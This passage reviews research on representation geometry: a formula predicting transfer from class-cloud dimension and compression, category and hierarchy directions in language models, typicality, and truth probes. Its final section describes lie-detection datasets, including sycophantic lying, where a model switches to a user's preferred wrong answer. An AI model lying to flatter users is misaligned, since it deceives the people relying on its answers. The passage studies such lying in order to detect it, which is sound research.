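The critical number of neurons, N_crit, is the smallest n at which a flat boundary can still separate the projected clouds at least half the time. A low N_crit means that the classes are easy to tell apart. For P clouds, it depends on three properties of their geometry:

N_crit = P · D / [Ψ · (1 + R⁻²)]

- D, the effective dimension, is roughly the number of directions in which the members of a class vary.
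- R, the effective radius, is the size of that variation compared with the length of the vector to the cloud's centre.
- Ψ (psi), the effective utility, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how efficiently the network has compressed its classes. It falls when the variation within a class shrinks without making the classes easier to separate.

All three measures give more weight to the points that matter for telling classes apart. For each of many random directions, the calculation finds one such point, called an anchor point, in each cloud. Anchor points are similar to support vectors, the training examples closest to the boundary in a classical method of linear classification. D and R describe how the anchor points vary around their own average.

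For two clouds with D = 10, Ψ = 0.9 and R = 1, the formula gives

N_crit = 2 · 10 / [0.9 · (1 + 1)] ≈ 11

Halving D to 5 halves N_crit to about 5.6. Halving R to 0.5 instead lowers it to about 4.4, and halving Ψ doubles it to about 22.

In a real network, the three properties don't change independently. Suppose both clouds shrink to a tenth of their size, so R is 0.1. With the same D and Ψ, N_crit would be 0.22, which is impossible because separating anything takes at least one dimension. Shrinking a cloud doesn't change its shape, so D stays roughly the same and Ψ has to fall. In neural collapse, where each cloud shrinks to a point, Ψ approaches zero. Once two clouds are small compared with the distance between them, shrinking them further removes information about individual images and barely improves their separation.

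### Networks that look equally good on CIFAR-10

Chou and colleagues first trained networks of five designs (ResNet, VGG, MobileNet, EfficientNet and DenseNet) on CIFAR-10. They trained each design with two optimisers (SGD and AdamW), four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and three random starting points. All the networks reached more than 99% accuracy on the training images and between 88% and 95% on the test images.

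Chou and colleagues then froze each network and trained a linear probe on its vectors to classify images from CIFAR-100, whose 100 categories don't overlap with CIFAR-10's. Probe accuracy varied much more across the networks than CIFAR-10 accuracy did. A plot on the researchers' conference poster shows probe accuracy on an axis running from 40% to 80%.

For each design and optimiser, they calculated how closely each marker followed the probe's accuracy across the training settings. The table gives six of the 16 comparisons, with markers measured on CIFAR-10's test images. The participation ratio is a simpler measure of dimension that treats all the images in a class alike. It equals (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …), where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of a cloud along its main directions. Ten equal variances give 10, while variances of 9 and 1 give about 1.2.

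| Network and optimiser | ID test accuracy | Participation ratio | D | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-18, AdamW | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| VGG-19, SGD | −0.96 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| VGG-19, AdamW | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| DenseNet, SGD | −0.24 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| DenseNet, AdamW | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Across all 16 comparisons, the correlation ranged from 0.62 to 0.95 for D, from 0.62 to 0.94 for Ψ, and from −0.96 to 0.76 for ID test accuracy. Choosing the most accurate network therefore helped in some cases and was close to the worst choice in others. Among VGG-19 networks trained with SGD, those that did slightly better on CIFAR-10 were consistently worse on new categories.

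A measure of neural collapse was also less consistent than D, with correlations from −0.50 to 0.89. R had no stable relation to transfer either. The results for D and Ψ were similar when shrunken ImageNet photographs replaced CIFAR-100. They were also similar when the markers were measured on the training images, so a researcher could calculate D and Ψ without setting aside test data.

### Why easy separation can forecast poor transfer

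A low D makes the familiar classes easier to separate but predicts worse results on new ones. The formula for N_crit covers only the classes the network was trained on. Discarding differences among dogs lowers D and makes dogs easier to separate from cats, but a later task may need those differences, as with neural collapse.

Ψ shows when a network has discarded more variation within its classes than it needed to in order to separate them. In the earlier example, D was 10, Ψ was 0.9 and R was 1. A second network with D = 8, Ψ = 0.72 and the same R has exactly the same N_crit, about 11. Its familiar classes are no easier to separate, although their members vary in fewer directions. Low D and low Ψ together therefore suggest this unnecessary loss of variation, which Chou and colleagues call overspecialisation.

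Chou and colleagues point out a limit to this explanation. Networks with random weights have a very high D but transfer badly, because their vectors vary in many directions unrelated to objects. A higher D is a sign of better transfer only among networks that have already learned to classify familiar images about equally well.

D also does not rank networks of different designs. In Chou and colleagues' later tests, D was 13.1 for one MobileNet and 9.6 for one vision transformer, but a probe identified car models with 53% accuracy from the MobileNet's vectors and 80% from the transformer's. D is useful for choosing between versions of one network, but it does not predict how accurate any of them will be.

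### Two releases of the same network

The PyTorch library offers many ImageNet networks with two sets of trained weights, v1 and v2. The v2 weights come from a newer training procedure and always have higher ImageNet accuracy, so most people would choose them. For 20 of these networks, Chou and colleagues used the markers to forecast which set would transfer better. They made a forecast only if one set had both a higher D and a higher Ψ, by more than the measurement uncertainty. To check the forecasts, they trained linear probes on nine other datasets of pets, flowers, food, plant and animal species, places, cars, textures, aircraft and skin lesions.

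Here are three of the designs, with accuracy in per cent on ImageNet and three of the other datasets.

| Network | Weights | D | Ψ | ImageNet | Cars | Aircraft | Pets | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet X (1.6GF) | v1 | 11.35 | 0.935 | 77.0 | 54.0 | 40.4 | 91.9 | 8 of 9 |
| | v2 | 9.19 | 0.908 | 79.7 | 40.5 | 23.0 | 92.4 | |
| WideResNet-50 | v1 | 9.19 | 0.914 | 78.5 | 42.3 | 27.6 | 92.0 | 8 of 9 |
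| | v2 | 10.59 | 0.925 | 81.6 | 47.5 | 28.0 | 93.2 | |
| ViT-H/14 | v1 | 9.89 | 0.946 | 85.7 | 85.5 | 46.9 | 96.3 | 1 of 9 |
| | v2 | 8.32 | 0.907 | 88.6 | 88.9 | 55.2 | 96.7 | |

The RegNet's new weights were nearly 3 points more accurate than the older ones on ImageNet but 17 points less accurate on aircraft. Choosing by the markers would have selected the older weights. Forecasts from the markers were correct in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Chou and colleagues report that choosing the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy was correct 37% of the time.

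The number of designs behind these figures is not entirely clear. Chou and colleagues write that the markers gave a forecast for 15 of the 20 designs, but their table lists only 14, which matches the 126 comparisons across nine datasets. Their poster includes a fifteenth, a ResNeXt with five correct forecasts out of nine. Adding it gives 97 of 135, or 72%. The 37% for ImageNet accuracy is 67 of 180 comparisons, so it probably covers all 20 designs. On the 126 comparisons alone, ImageNet accuracy picked the better set 40 times, or 32%.

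But ImageNet accuracy is a weak baseline here, because it always favours v2. Always choosing v1 would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%). The markers pointed to v1 for 13 of the 14 designs, so their whole advantage over always choosing v1 comes from the WideResNet, where they were right eight times instead of once.

The comparisons are also not fully independent. Eight of the 14 designs are RegNets, and the newer training procedures have much in common. They often include label smoothing, for example, which moves a little of the probability in each training label from the correct category to the others. If such a change both lowers D and harms transfer, the RegNets amount to one observation repeated eight times. A harder test would use pairs of weights in which the newer set is better only half the time.

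### Where the forecast failed

The markers did worst on the two largest vision transformers, with one correct forecast out of nine for ViT-H/14 and four for ViT-L/16. For transformers, v1 and v2 mean something different. Both start from a network pretrained on other images, but v1 trains only a new last layer on ImageNet, while v2 fine-tunes the whole network. Fine-tuning lowered D and Ψ, as expected from the theory of overspecialisation, but ViT-H/14 improved on seven of the nine datasets. The further training may have improved its features in ways that D and Ψ don't capture.

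The markers' success also varied between datasets. In Chou and colleagues' table, they were right for all 14 designs on food and 13 on flowers, but only four on pets. ImageNet already contains many breeds of dog and several of cat, so pets are hardly a new category for these networks. The variation lost in v2 was probably not needed for pets. Higher ImageNet accuracy was the better guide on that dataset, correct for 11 of the 14 designs.

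Chou and colleagues found a similar result when they tested the CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10 images corrupted by noise, fog, changed brightness or other damage. ID test accuracy was the best predictor of accuracy on the corrupted images, though not a reliable one in every case. The relation between transfer and a high D did not hold for these images. This fits the results of Miller and colleagues, whose line also concerns shifts that leave the categories unchanged. Discarding differences among dogs need not harm a network's ability to recognise the same ten categories in fog.

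On the PyTorch networks, other simple measures of spread, including the neural collapse measure and the participation ratio, also gave correct predictions between 62% and 76% of the time, alone or in pairs. Some pairs did slightly better than D and Ψ. These results support the general idea that too little variation within classes is a warning sign for transfer more than they support the particular formula using D and Ψ.

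The forecast also applies mainly to frozen networks. When Chou and colleagues trained all the layers on flowers or cars, v1 and v2 ended up about equally accurate, although v1 sometimes improved faster at first. A user with the data and computing power to retrain the whole network would gain little from choosing between them by geometry.

### Whether the geometry causes the failure

An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (Chou, Le and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to an experiment on causes because it varied how strongly a network learns features. In lazy learning, the network fits the labels while its internal features stay almost unchanged from the start of training. In rich learning, it reshapes its features to suit the task. A scale factor on the network's output controls where training falls between these extremes.

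The outcome measure was manifold capacity, P/N_crit, where P is the number of classes and N_crit is the number of dimensions needed to separate them. For two classes with an N_crit of 11, the capacity is about 0.18. Richer feature learning raised the capacity by making the clouds of the familiar classes easier to separate, but networks at the rich extreme were overspecialised and generalised less well to new categories. Random networks also transfer poorly, so the best degree of feature learning for transfer lies between the extremes.

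Changing the scale factor shows that training affects both geometry and transfer, but not that the geometry causes the transfer. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, learning rate and weight decay could likewise have affected D and the probe's accuracy separately. If so, D would still be useful for choosing between networks, but a training method that raised D directly might not improve transfer. For instance, it could add variation in random directions, which would increase the dimension of every cloud without helping transfer. Chou and colleagues suggest training with geometric penalties as future work. The closest existing test is Harun and colleagues' experiment with a loss term that pushes vectors apart. It improved transfer, but it changed the degree of collapse as well as D.

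The proposed link to spurious features is also untested. Chou and colleagues argue that a network with low D and Ψ relies on few features, like one that recognises cows by the grass. But representing the background as well as the animal adds directions of variation, so a network that does this might have a higher D than one that ignores backgrounds. Learning about backgrounds could help it classify places without helping it recognise a cow on a beach. Measuring D on networks with a known shortcut, such as those trained on Waterbirds, would test the link directly and show whether D can detect failures of the readout, which are hard to predict from the representation.

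Finally, D is one number for a whole network, so it cannot identify the images or categories on which the network will fail. *Lossy Superposition* describes a more specific forecast for language models, based on the directions that represent two concepts. The model combines the concepts reliably, for example in multi-step reasoning questions, when their directions are nearly at right angles, and is more likely to make a mistake when the directions interfere with each other. Researchers can therefore identify error-prone combinations before writing any test questions.

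## Everyday nouns in language models

An image classifier has one weight vector for each of its categories, so researchers know where to look for "dog". A language model has no such vector for the category of animals. It learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, and its last step has one weight vector w(y) for each token y. The model computes a vector h for the text so far and gives each token the score

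score(y) = w(y) · h

The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, as in an image classifier. Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. The words "Dog", "cats", "Tiger" and "animal" each have a weight vector, but the category of animals has no vector of its own. If the model represents the category, it must do so through something that the vectors of all the animal words have in common.

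### A category as a direction

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, define that common element by its effect. A vector a represents "animal" if adding it to h makes an animal word more likely to come next but doesn't change which animal is likely. Adding α times a to h raises the score of each token by α a · w(y), so the odds of "dog" against "cat" change by the factor

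e^(α a · (w(dog) − w(cat)))

This factor is 1 for every α only if a · w(dog) = a · w(cat). All animal words must therefore have the same dot product with a. By the same reasoning, all other words share a single dot product with a, and a suitable choice of origin makes it zero. Park and colleagues also fix the length of a so that the dot product is |a|² for every animal word.

As an example of a hierarchy, suppose the vector for "animal" is (1, 0) and the vector for "mammal" is (1, 1).

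| Word | Weight vector | Score gained from the animal vector | Score gained from the mammal vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, cat | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| sparrow | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| oak | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The animal vector boosts dogs and sparrows equally, and the mammal vector boosts only the mammals. Their difference, (0, 1), is at right angles to the animal vector. Park and colleagues prove that, for any category and a narrower one within it, the difference between their vectors is at right angles to the broader category's vector. Otherwise, a step towards "animal" would also favour mammals over birds or the reverse. Angles depend on how the dimensions are scaled, so Park and colleagues first whiten the weight vectors, as Holstege and colleagues did with image vectors.

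Each category in a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, has its own vector, and these vectors are the corners of a simplex. Four alternatives form a tetrahedron, though its edges need not be equal in length, unlike those in neural collapse. Each level of the hierarchy has its own simplex, at right angles to those of the levels above it.

### Tests on WordNet

Park and colleagues tested this on WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They grouped all the words below each entry, so "dog" counted as both a mammal and an animal, and kept the 593 noun and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words in Gemma-2B's vocabulary. They estimated each category's vector from some of its words by looking for a direction along which those words had nearly the same dot product. They then measured the remaining words along that direction.

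In theory, a · w(y)/|a|² is 1 for members and 0 for other words. For most noun categories, its average was close to 1 for members left out of the estimate and close to 0 for random words. When Park and colleagues shuffled the weight vectors among the tokens, the left-out members could no longer be distinguished from random words. The results for LLaMA-3-8B, a larger model from Meta, were similar. The vectors of animal words therefore have something in common that extends to animal words not used in the estimate.

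The simplexes and right angles are weaker evidence. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that both are trivial in high-dimensional spaces, and obtained similar results from random vectors. Any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron, and four random points in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions almost never lie in one plane.

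The right angles can arise simply because the words for "mammal" are also among the words for "animal". Suppose 100 animal words have vectors of length 1, all at right angles to each other, as random vectors nearly are in a large space. Take the average of all 100 as the animal vector and the average of any 20 of them as the mammal vector:

animal · animal = 100 · (1/100)² = 0.01

mammal · animal = 20 · (1/20) · (1/100) = 0.01

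The two are equal, so the difference between the mammal and animal vectors is exactly at right angles to the animal vector, whatever the words mean. In a reply on the forum LessWrong, Park accepted the point about overlapping word lists. An arbitrary category of "dog", "sandwich" and "running" also gives right angles if the parent category contains the same three words plus a few others. Park therefore added a test that estimates the two vectors from separate words. If the 20 mammal words in the example were not among the 100 animal words, the cosine would be −0.41, so a value near zero in this test would indicate a real relation in meaning.

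The method also covers only single-token words. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the method therefore can't test whether a model represents Babe Ruth as a baseball player.

### Geometry from words that appear together

A model may not need any special mechanism for hierarchies to end up with this geometry. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, measured how much more often two words appear near each other than chance would predict. This excess fell roughly exponentially with the number of steps d between the words in WordNet. In their example of a small tree of organisms, the fitted curve was

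f(d) = 1.967 · e^(−1.235d)

Birds and fish are two steps apart, through "animal", which gives 0.17. Birds and trees are four steps apart, which gives 0.014.

Word2vec, an older method that learns one vector per word, depends only on such co-occurrence. In the idealised case, the dot product of two word vectors equals f(d). The spread of the vectors along a direction then follows from the curve. For the direction that separates flowers and trees from birds and fish, and the one that separates birds from fish, it is

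plants against animals: f(0) + f(2) − 2f(4) = 2.11

birds against fish: f(0) − f(2) = 1.80

The broad division has the larger spread because the words within each branch reinforce each other. Nava and Wyart prove that if co-occurrence in a regular tree is positive and falls with distance, the strongest directions separate the broad branches and weaker ones separate the finer branches.

Nava and Wyart then sampled many WordNet trees of 15 words and compared the strongest directions with this prediction. The match was much better than with shuffled labels, both in word2vec and in Gemma 2B. They also built artificial vectors from the fitted curve alone and found that these nearly passed Park and colleagues' test for right angles. This result is less convincing because they estimated each category's vector from a random 70% of its words, so the lists for a category and its parent still overlapped.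 The order of the strongest directions is better evidence because it doesn't depend on such lists. Their theory covers word2vec but not transformer training, so the match in Gemma is an observation that the theory doesn't explain.

If Nava and Wyart are right, a language model's category of animals is based on which words appear near animal words. Those nearby words correlate with being an animal but don't make something an animal. For example, "dog" also appears near "leash", and a leash is not an animal.

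### Human categories and human typicality

Taken exactly, Park and colleagues' theorem does not allow for typicality, because "cat" must be as much an animal as "dog", and "penguin" as much a bird as "robin". They expect the dot products in a real model to vary slightly around the common value, so typicality might appear in that variation or along other directions.

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, looked for it with data from three classic experiments, two by Eleanor Rosch (1973 and 1975) and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg (1978). The data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, with people's ratings of how typical each item is. They took vectors for the items from more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters. Static vectors are what a model looks up for a word before any processing. Contextual vectors come from the later layers, after the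 model has been given the word in a sentence such as "This is a robin."

Shani and colleagues first tested whether the vectors fall into the human categories. They grouped the vectors using k-means, which divides items into a chosen number of groups by repeatedly assigning each item to the nearest group average and recalculating the averages. They then compared these groups with the human categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. They report an average of about 0.45 for static vectors and 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60. In OLMo-7B, whose developers released copies saved during training, agreement rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps.

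The average of 0.45 for static vectors is doubtful. In the same paper's detailed results, BERT-large scores only 0.16 to 0.27 on the three datasets, Gemma 2 27B scores about 0.1, and no listed language model exceeds 0.29.

To measure typicality, Shani and colleagues took the cosine between each item's vector and the vector of its category's name, for example between "robin" and "bird". They then calculated the rank correlation between these cosines and the human ratings. Here are the results for some of the models.

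| Model | Static vectors: 1973, 1975, 1978 data | Best layer for clustering: 1973, 1975, 1978 data |
|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 0.44, 0.35, 0.44 | (no layers) |
| CLIP's text network (ViT-B/32) | 0.53, 0.32, 0.29 | 0.13, 0.06, 0.15 |
| BERT-large | 0.38, 0.28, 0.25 | −0.12, 0.15, 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.28, 0.14, 0.20 | 0.05, 0.11, 0.10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.15, 0.16, 0.16 | −0.11, 0.02, 0.05 |

Most correlations for models that predict the next token were below 0.2. The layers that best separated the categories usually did worse on typicality than the static vectors, and word2vec, from 2013, did better than nearly all the large models.

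Some of this weakness may come from the measure, which compares each item with the category's name. The word "bird" has its own uses, so its vector is not the average of the vectors for individual birds, and a prototype theorist would want the distance to that average. The captions of Shani and colleagues' tables say the comparison is with the average, which contradicts their account of the method. Llama also splits each item into about 2.2 tokens on average, so its static vectors combine fragments that may mean little alone. But Gemma splits items no more often than BERT does, and its correlations are still mostly lower than BERT's.

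Other ways of measuring typicality in models give higher correlations with human ratings. Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) review several in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*. Misra and colleagues (2021) tested models on sentences such as "football is a sport" and found correlations of 0.24 to 0.41. Heyman and Heyman (2024) found correlations of 0.60 to 0.64 for ChatGPT's typicality ratings. These studies used different models and items, but a model may well contain information about typicality that a plain cosine does not capture.

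### Are human categories inefficient?

Shani and colleagues explain the weak typicality by compression. They score a grouping of N items into groups of n₁, n₂ and so on by

L = I + β · D

I = log₂ N − (n₁ log₂ n₁ + n₂ log₂ n₂ + …) / N

D is the average squared distance between an item and its group's average. I is the number of bits of information that an item's group gives about which item it is. For eight items, I is 0 if they are all in one group, 1 if they are in two groups of four, and 3 if each is alone. Larger groups lower I but usually raise D, and a low L means a good compromise between the two.

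With β set to 1, k-means clusters of the models' vectors had a lower L than the human categories for every number of clusters Shani and colleagues tried. They conclude that language models compress meaning aggressively, whereas people keep categories that look "inefficient" but preserve nuances useful for flexible reasoning.

The comparison favours k-means because k-means reduces D, and D is measured with the model's distances even for the human categories, since the human data are ratings rather than vectors. Suppose a model places four items at 0, 1, 4 and 5 on a line. K-means groups 0 with 1 and 4 with 5, so D is 0.25. If people group 0 with 4 and 1 with 5, for a reason the line doesn't capture, D is 4. Both groupings have an I of 1, so L is 1.25 for k-means and 5 for people. A higher L for people therefore shows mainly that they group items differently from k-means, which the adjusted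 mutual information had already shown. The result isn't fully determined in advance, because k-means ignores I, but the comparison isn't a fair test of human efficiency, which would need distances from people's own similarity judgments.

The effect of β also depends on the scale of the vectors. Doubling the length of every vector multiplies D by four and leaves I unchanged, so β = 1 isn't comparable across models unless their vectors have a common scale.

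By contrast, research by Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues, which Shani and colleagues cite, applied a related measure to the names people use for colours, artefacts and animals and concluded that these names reflect efficient coding. Whether a category is efficient depends on what counts as a loss. Shani and colleagues' results also provide no evidence that compression makes a model less flexible. Among 13 models, L had no significant correlation (−0.20) with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

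### Good classification with weak typicality

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found categories that resemble human ones more closely by using vectors for descriptions instead of single words (*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*). They gave LLaMA3-70B several descriptions with their matching words, then a new description, and took the vector from which the model predicts the missing word. With 24 examples, the model produced the exact word intended 89.5% of the time.

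In one variation, Xu and colleagues included the description the model had to name in the prompt, paired with a meaningless label. When this was the only example, the model copied the label. As they added correct examples of other concepts, the model increasingly gave the proper word instead. Chan and colleagues' small transformers had compared whole items when the information was in the prompt, but here knowledge from training could override an exact match in the prompt.

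Xu and colleagues then assigned each object to the human-labelled category, such as animals or food, with the nearest average vector. This prototype rule was right for 90.6% of the objects, compared with 77.9% with FastText, a method similar to word2vec. An exemplar rule gave comparable results.

This accuracy is compatible with a weak typicality correlation, because an item only has to be closer to its own category's average than to the others to be classified correctly. Suppose the average bird is at 0 on a line and the average piece of furniture is at 100. If the robin is at 4 and the penguin at 1, the prototype rule classifies both correctly but makes the penguin the more typical bird. Reversing the typicality order of birds between −5 and 5 would reverse the typicality correlation without changing the accuracy. An exemplar rule also succeeds when categories are this far apart, so the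 90.6% accuracy is no more evidence of stored averages than the good fit of prototype models on CIFAR-10H was.

Xu and colleagues did find graded information inside the categories when they used the vectors to predict how people rate a category's members on a particular feature, such as the speed of animals. The median correlation across 52 category-feature pairs was 0.82. People presumably judge typicality from several such features, and cosine similarity doesn't isolate the relevant ones. Fitted weights made a large difference for photographs, and fitting them to typicality ratings for words would show how much of the human typicality ordering the word vectors contain.

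The vectors were less human-like for visual properties. In the odd-one-out task with images from THINGS, they predicted 52.4% of people's choices. Chance is 33%, and disagreement between people limits accuracy to about 67.7%. The largest errors occurred when people chose by colour or texture.

### Atypical and rare members

Weak typicality would matter most for atypical members of a category. A model that used a prototype rule should make more mistakes about penguins than about robins, whereas Park and colleagues' exact geometry implies no difference. An exemplar rule could handle penguins well if the training text contained enough about similar birds. A test has to separate the effect of atypicality from that of word rarity, because people write less about many atypical birds, and vectors learned from co-occurrence are noisier for words that appear less often.

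There is little evidence on whether the models' errors fall on atypical items, and the accuracies above don't show this because they are averages over all items. According to Pedrotti and colleagues' review, the models that Misra and colleagues tested distinguished typical from atypical items less clearly than people do, but this finding concerns ratings, not errors.

Shani and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about rarity. When they translated their items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, larger models matched the human categories better than smaller ones did. In English, size made no systematic difference. They suggest that the small models were trained on too little text in the other languages, though machine translation errors could also have contributed.

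Pedrotti and colleagues tested narrower categories in Italian. They asked 365 people to name kinds of 187 everyday things, such as dogs or pasta, and gave eight models the same task. They checked the models' answers by searching for each one in a large collection of Italian text. Llama 3.1 70B did best, with 82% of its answers present. On average across the models, 85% of answers for foods were present, compared with 52% for plants. People also named far fewer common kinds of plant (77) than of food (270).

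Many of the answers missing from the text collection followed the pattern of a real name. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, turned "5-armed candelabrum" into variants with other numbers of arms, such as 13. Pedrotti and colleagues conclude that models extend such patterns instead of drawing on knowledge of the things themselves. But a name can be missing from the collection even though the thing exists. Pedrotti and colleagues treat the model's "red California fir" as an invention, but the California red fir is a real tree. The check may therefore overstate the errors for the rare members that matter here.

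Typicality could also affect what a model infers. People are usually more willing to conclude that all birds have an unfamiliar gland if they learn that robins have it than if they learn that penguins do. Neither Shani and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues tested whether language models do the same. Researchers could test this by telling a model that one bird has an invented property and asking about other birds, using bird names that are about equally frequent. This would show whether typicality affects a model's inferences even where the cosine between "robin" and "bird" doesn't reveal it.

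## True and false statements in language models

A language model may also represent categories of whole statements, such as true and false ones. A model that has learned some geography could represent in its activations the difference between "The city of Paris is in France", which is true, and "The city of Paris is in Peru", which is false. But "Paris" appears near "France" much more often than near "Peru", so a model could separate these two statements by word association alone. Much of the research on truth as a category is designed to rule out substitutes for truth such as word association.

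### The difference between two averages

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for the category in three sizes of LLaMA-2, a family of language models from Meta. They built sets of simple statements from templates, for example that a city is in a certain country, that a Spanish word has a certain meaning, or that one number is larger than another. They gave the model one statement at a time and recorded its vector at the full stop, where the model seems to collect information about the whole statement. Their truth direction is the difference between the average vector of the true statements and that of the false ones:

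θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

A statement with vector h gets the score θ · h, where h is measured from the average of its dataset. If the training data contain equal numbers of true and false statements, a positive score on those data means that h is closer to μ(true) than to μ(false), which is the prototype rule with two prototypes.

Suppose each vector has only two numbers. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second is 2 if the city and the country often appear together and −2 if they don't. Training on the first two statements in the table gives θ = (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4). Training on all four gives θ = (1, 0) − (−1, 0) = (2, 0).

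| Statement | True? | Vector | Score with θ = (2, 4) | Score with θ = (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Peru | No | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Peru | Yes | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France | No | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

The first probe classifies all its training statements correctly but misclassifies both negated statements, because it gives association twice as much weight as truth. In the full set of four statements, association is no longer correlated with truth, so association cancels out of the averages.

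### Negated statements

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that probes designed by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell generalised poorly to negated statements. The probes were small neural networks trained on statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt them for a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Probes on the last layer classified 82.6% of statements about science correctly, although science was not among their training topics. They classified only 40.8% of negated statements correctly, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Adding the affirmative science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised this only to 52.6%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some other feature that correlates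 with truth in the training data.

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about cities together with the negations of those statements. Adding the negations improved accuracy on other datasets, mainly on negated statements about Spanish words. They also compared the directions that separate true from false statements in different datasets. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the directions for affirmative and negated city statements were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, then aligned in later layers.

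The example above can produce the same sequence without any change in how the model represents truth. The direction is (2, 4) for the affirmative statements and (2, −4) for the negated ones, and the cosine between them is −0.6. If association weakens from 2 to 1, the directions become (2, 2) and (2, −2), which are at right angles. If it weakens further to 0.5, the cosine is 0.6. So truth probes for two datasets can point in different directions even if both datasets share a truth feature.

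A probe might also detect probability instead of truth, since true text is often more predictable than false text. Truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that the largest model gave the city statements, but at −0.63 for the negated ones, because the model still gives a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark trained a probe to separate likely from unlikely endings of nonfactual text. This probe did worse than chance on some of the datasets where probable statements tend to be false, so the truth probes must have used something other than probability.

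*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested whether the wording alone could explain the results. A classifier trained only on short word sequences from the affirmative and negated city statements was 50% accurate on negated statements about Spanish words, compared with 96% and 99% for Marks and Tegmark's probes on the two larger models.

Marks and Tegmark also changed the 13-billion-parameter model's activations while it labelled statements about Spanish words as true or false. They added θ, computed from the city statements and their negations, to the vectors of false statements. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones, the effect was 0.85. A direction from logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, had an effect of only 0.33, although it classified about equally well. But the direction from likely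 and unlikely text reached 0.70, perhaps because true statements about Spanish words are also the probable ones. The intervention shows that these directions affect the model's answer, but it doesn't separate the effect of truth from that of probability.

*Truth is Universal*, a 2024 paper by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, attributes the failure on negations to the existence of two directions, one for truth in general and one that reverses when a statement is negated, as association does in the example. A classifier based on this idea separated simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. All these statements are uncontroversial, and Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they therefore can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

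### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Cities and Spanish vocabulary are both matters of fact. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared more varied kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. Their statements were true or false by definition (a triangle has three sides), as empirical fact, by logic, within fiction (Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor), or as ethical judgements about an action. They also built two datasets of lies:

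- In sycophantic lying, the model first answers a multiple-choice question about science or mathematics. It then gets the question again from a user who claims to be an expert and prefers a different answer. If the model switches to that answer, this counts as a lie.
- In expectation-inverted lying, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement then breaks the instruction, so Ying and colleagues count the true statements as the lies.

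Within each of the five kinds of truth, linear probes had an AUROC above 0.95. Probes trained on any one kind also did well on the other four, but were close to chance on the two datasets of lies. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, so it tended to rank false statements above true ones.

Much of this reversal comes from the labels, which mark true statements as lies. If the probe had learned literal truth from them, it would rank ordinary statements in exactly the wrong order, with an AUROC of 0. It could have done well if it had learned whether a statement violates the user's expectation, because a false statement also violates the expectation of a user who asks for a fact. The actual AUROC of 0.28 is closer to the result expected from a probe for literal truth.

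Ying and colleagues also asked whether the angle between two probes' directions explains how well one of them transfers to the other's data. The ordinary cosine between directions accounted for 56% of the variation in AUROC. A weighted version, the Mahalanobis cosine, accounted for 98%:

cos(A, B) = AᵀΣB / √(AᵀΣA · BᵀΣB)

Here A and B are the two directions and Σ is the covariance of the test data. Suppose A is (1, 1) and B is (1, −1), so their ordinary cosine is zero. If the variance of the vectors is a hundred times larger along the first dimension than along the second, the weighted cosine is 0.99/1.01, or 0.98. The two probes then give nearly the same scores, because the vectors vary little along the second dimension, where the probes disagree.

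The close fit is less surprising than it looks, because this formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If B classifies those data almost perfectly, A's scores can agree closely with B's only if A also classifies them well. Calculating the cosine requires a probe trained on labelled data of the new kind, which could be used to test A directly. The measure explains why transfer failed, but it can't be used to predict the failure before those labels exist.

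### What training on all kinds shows

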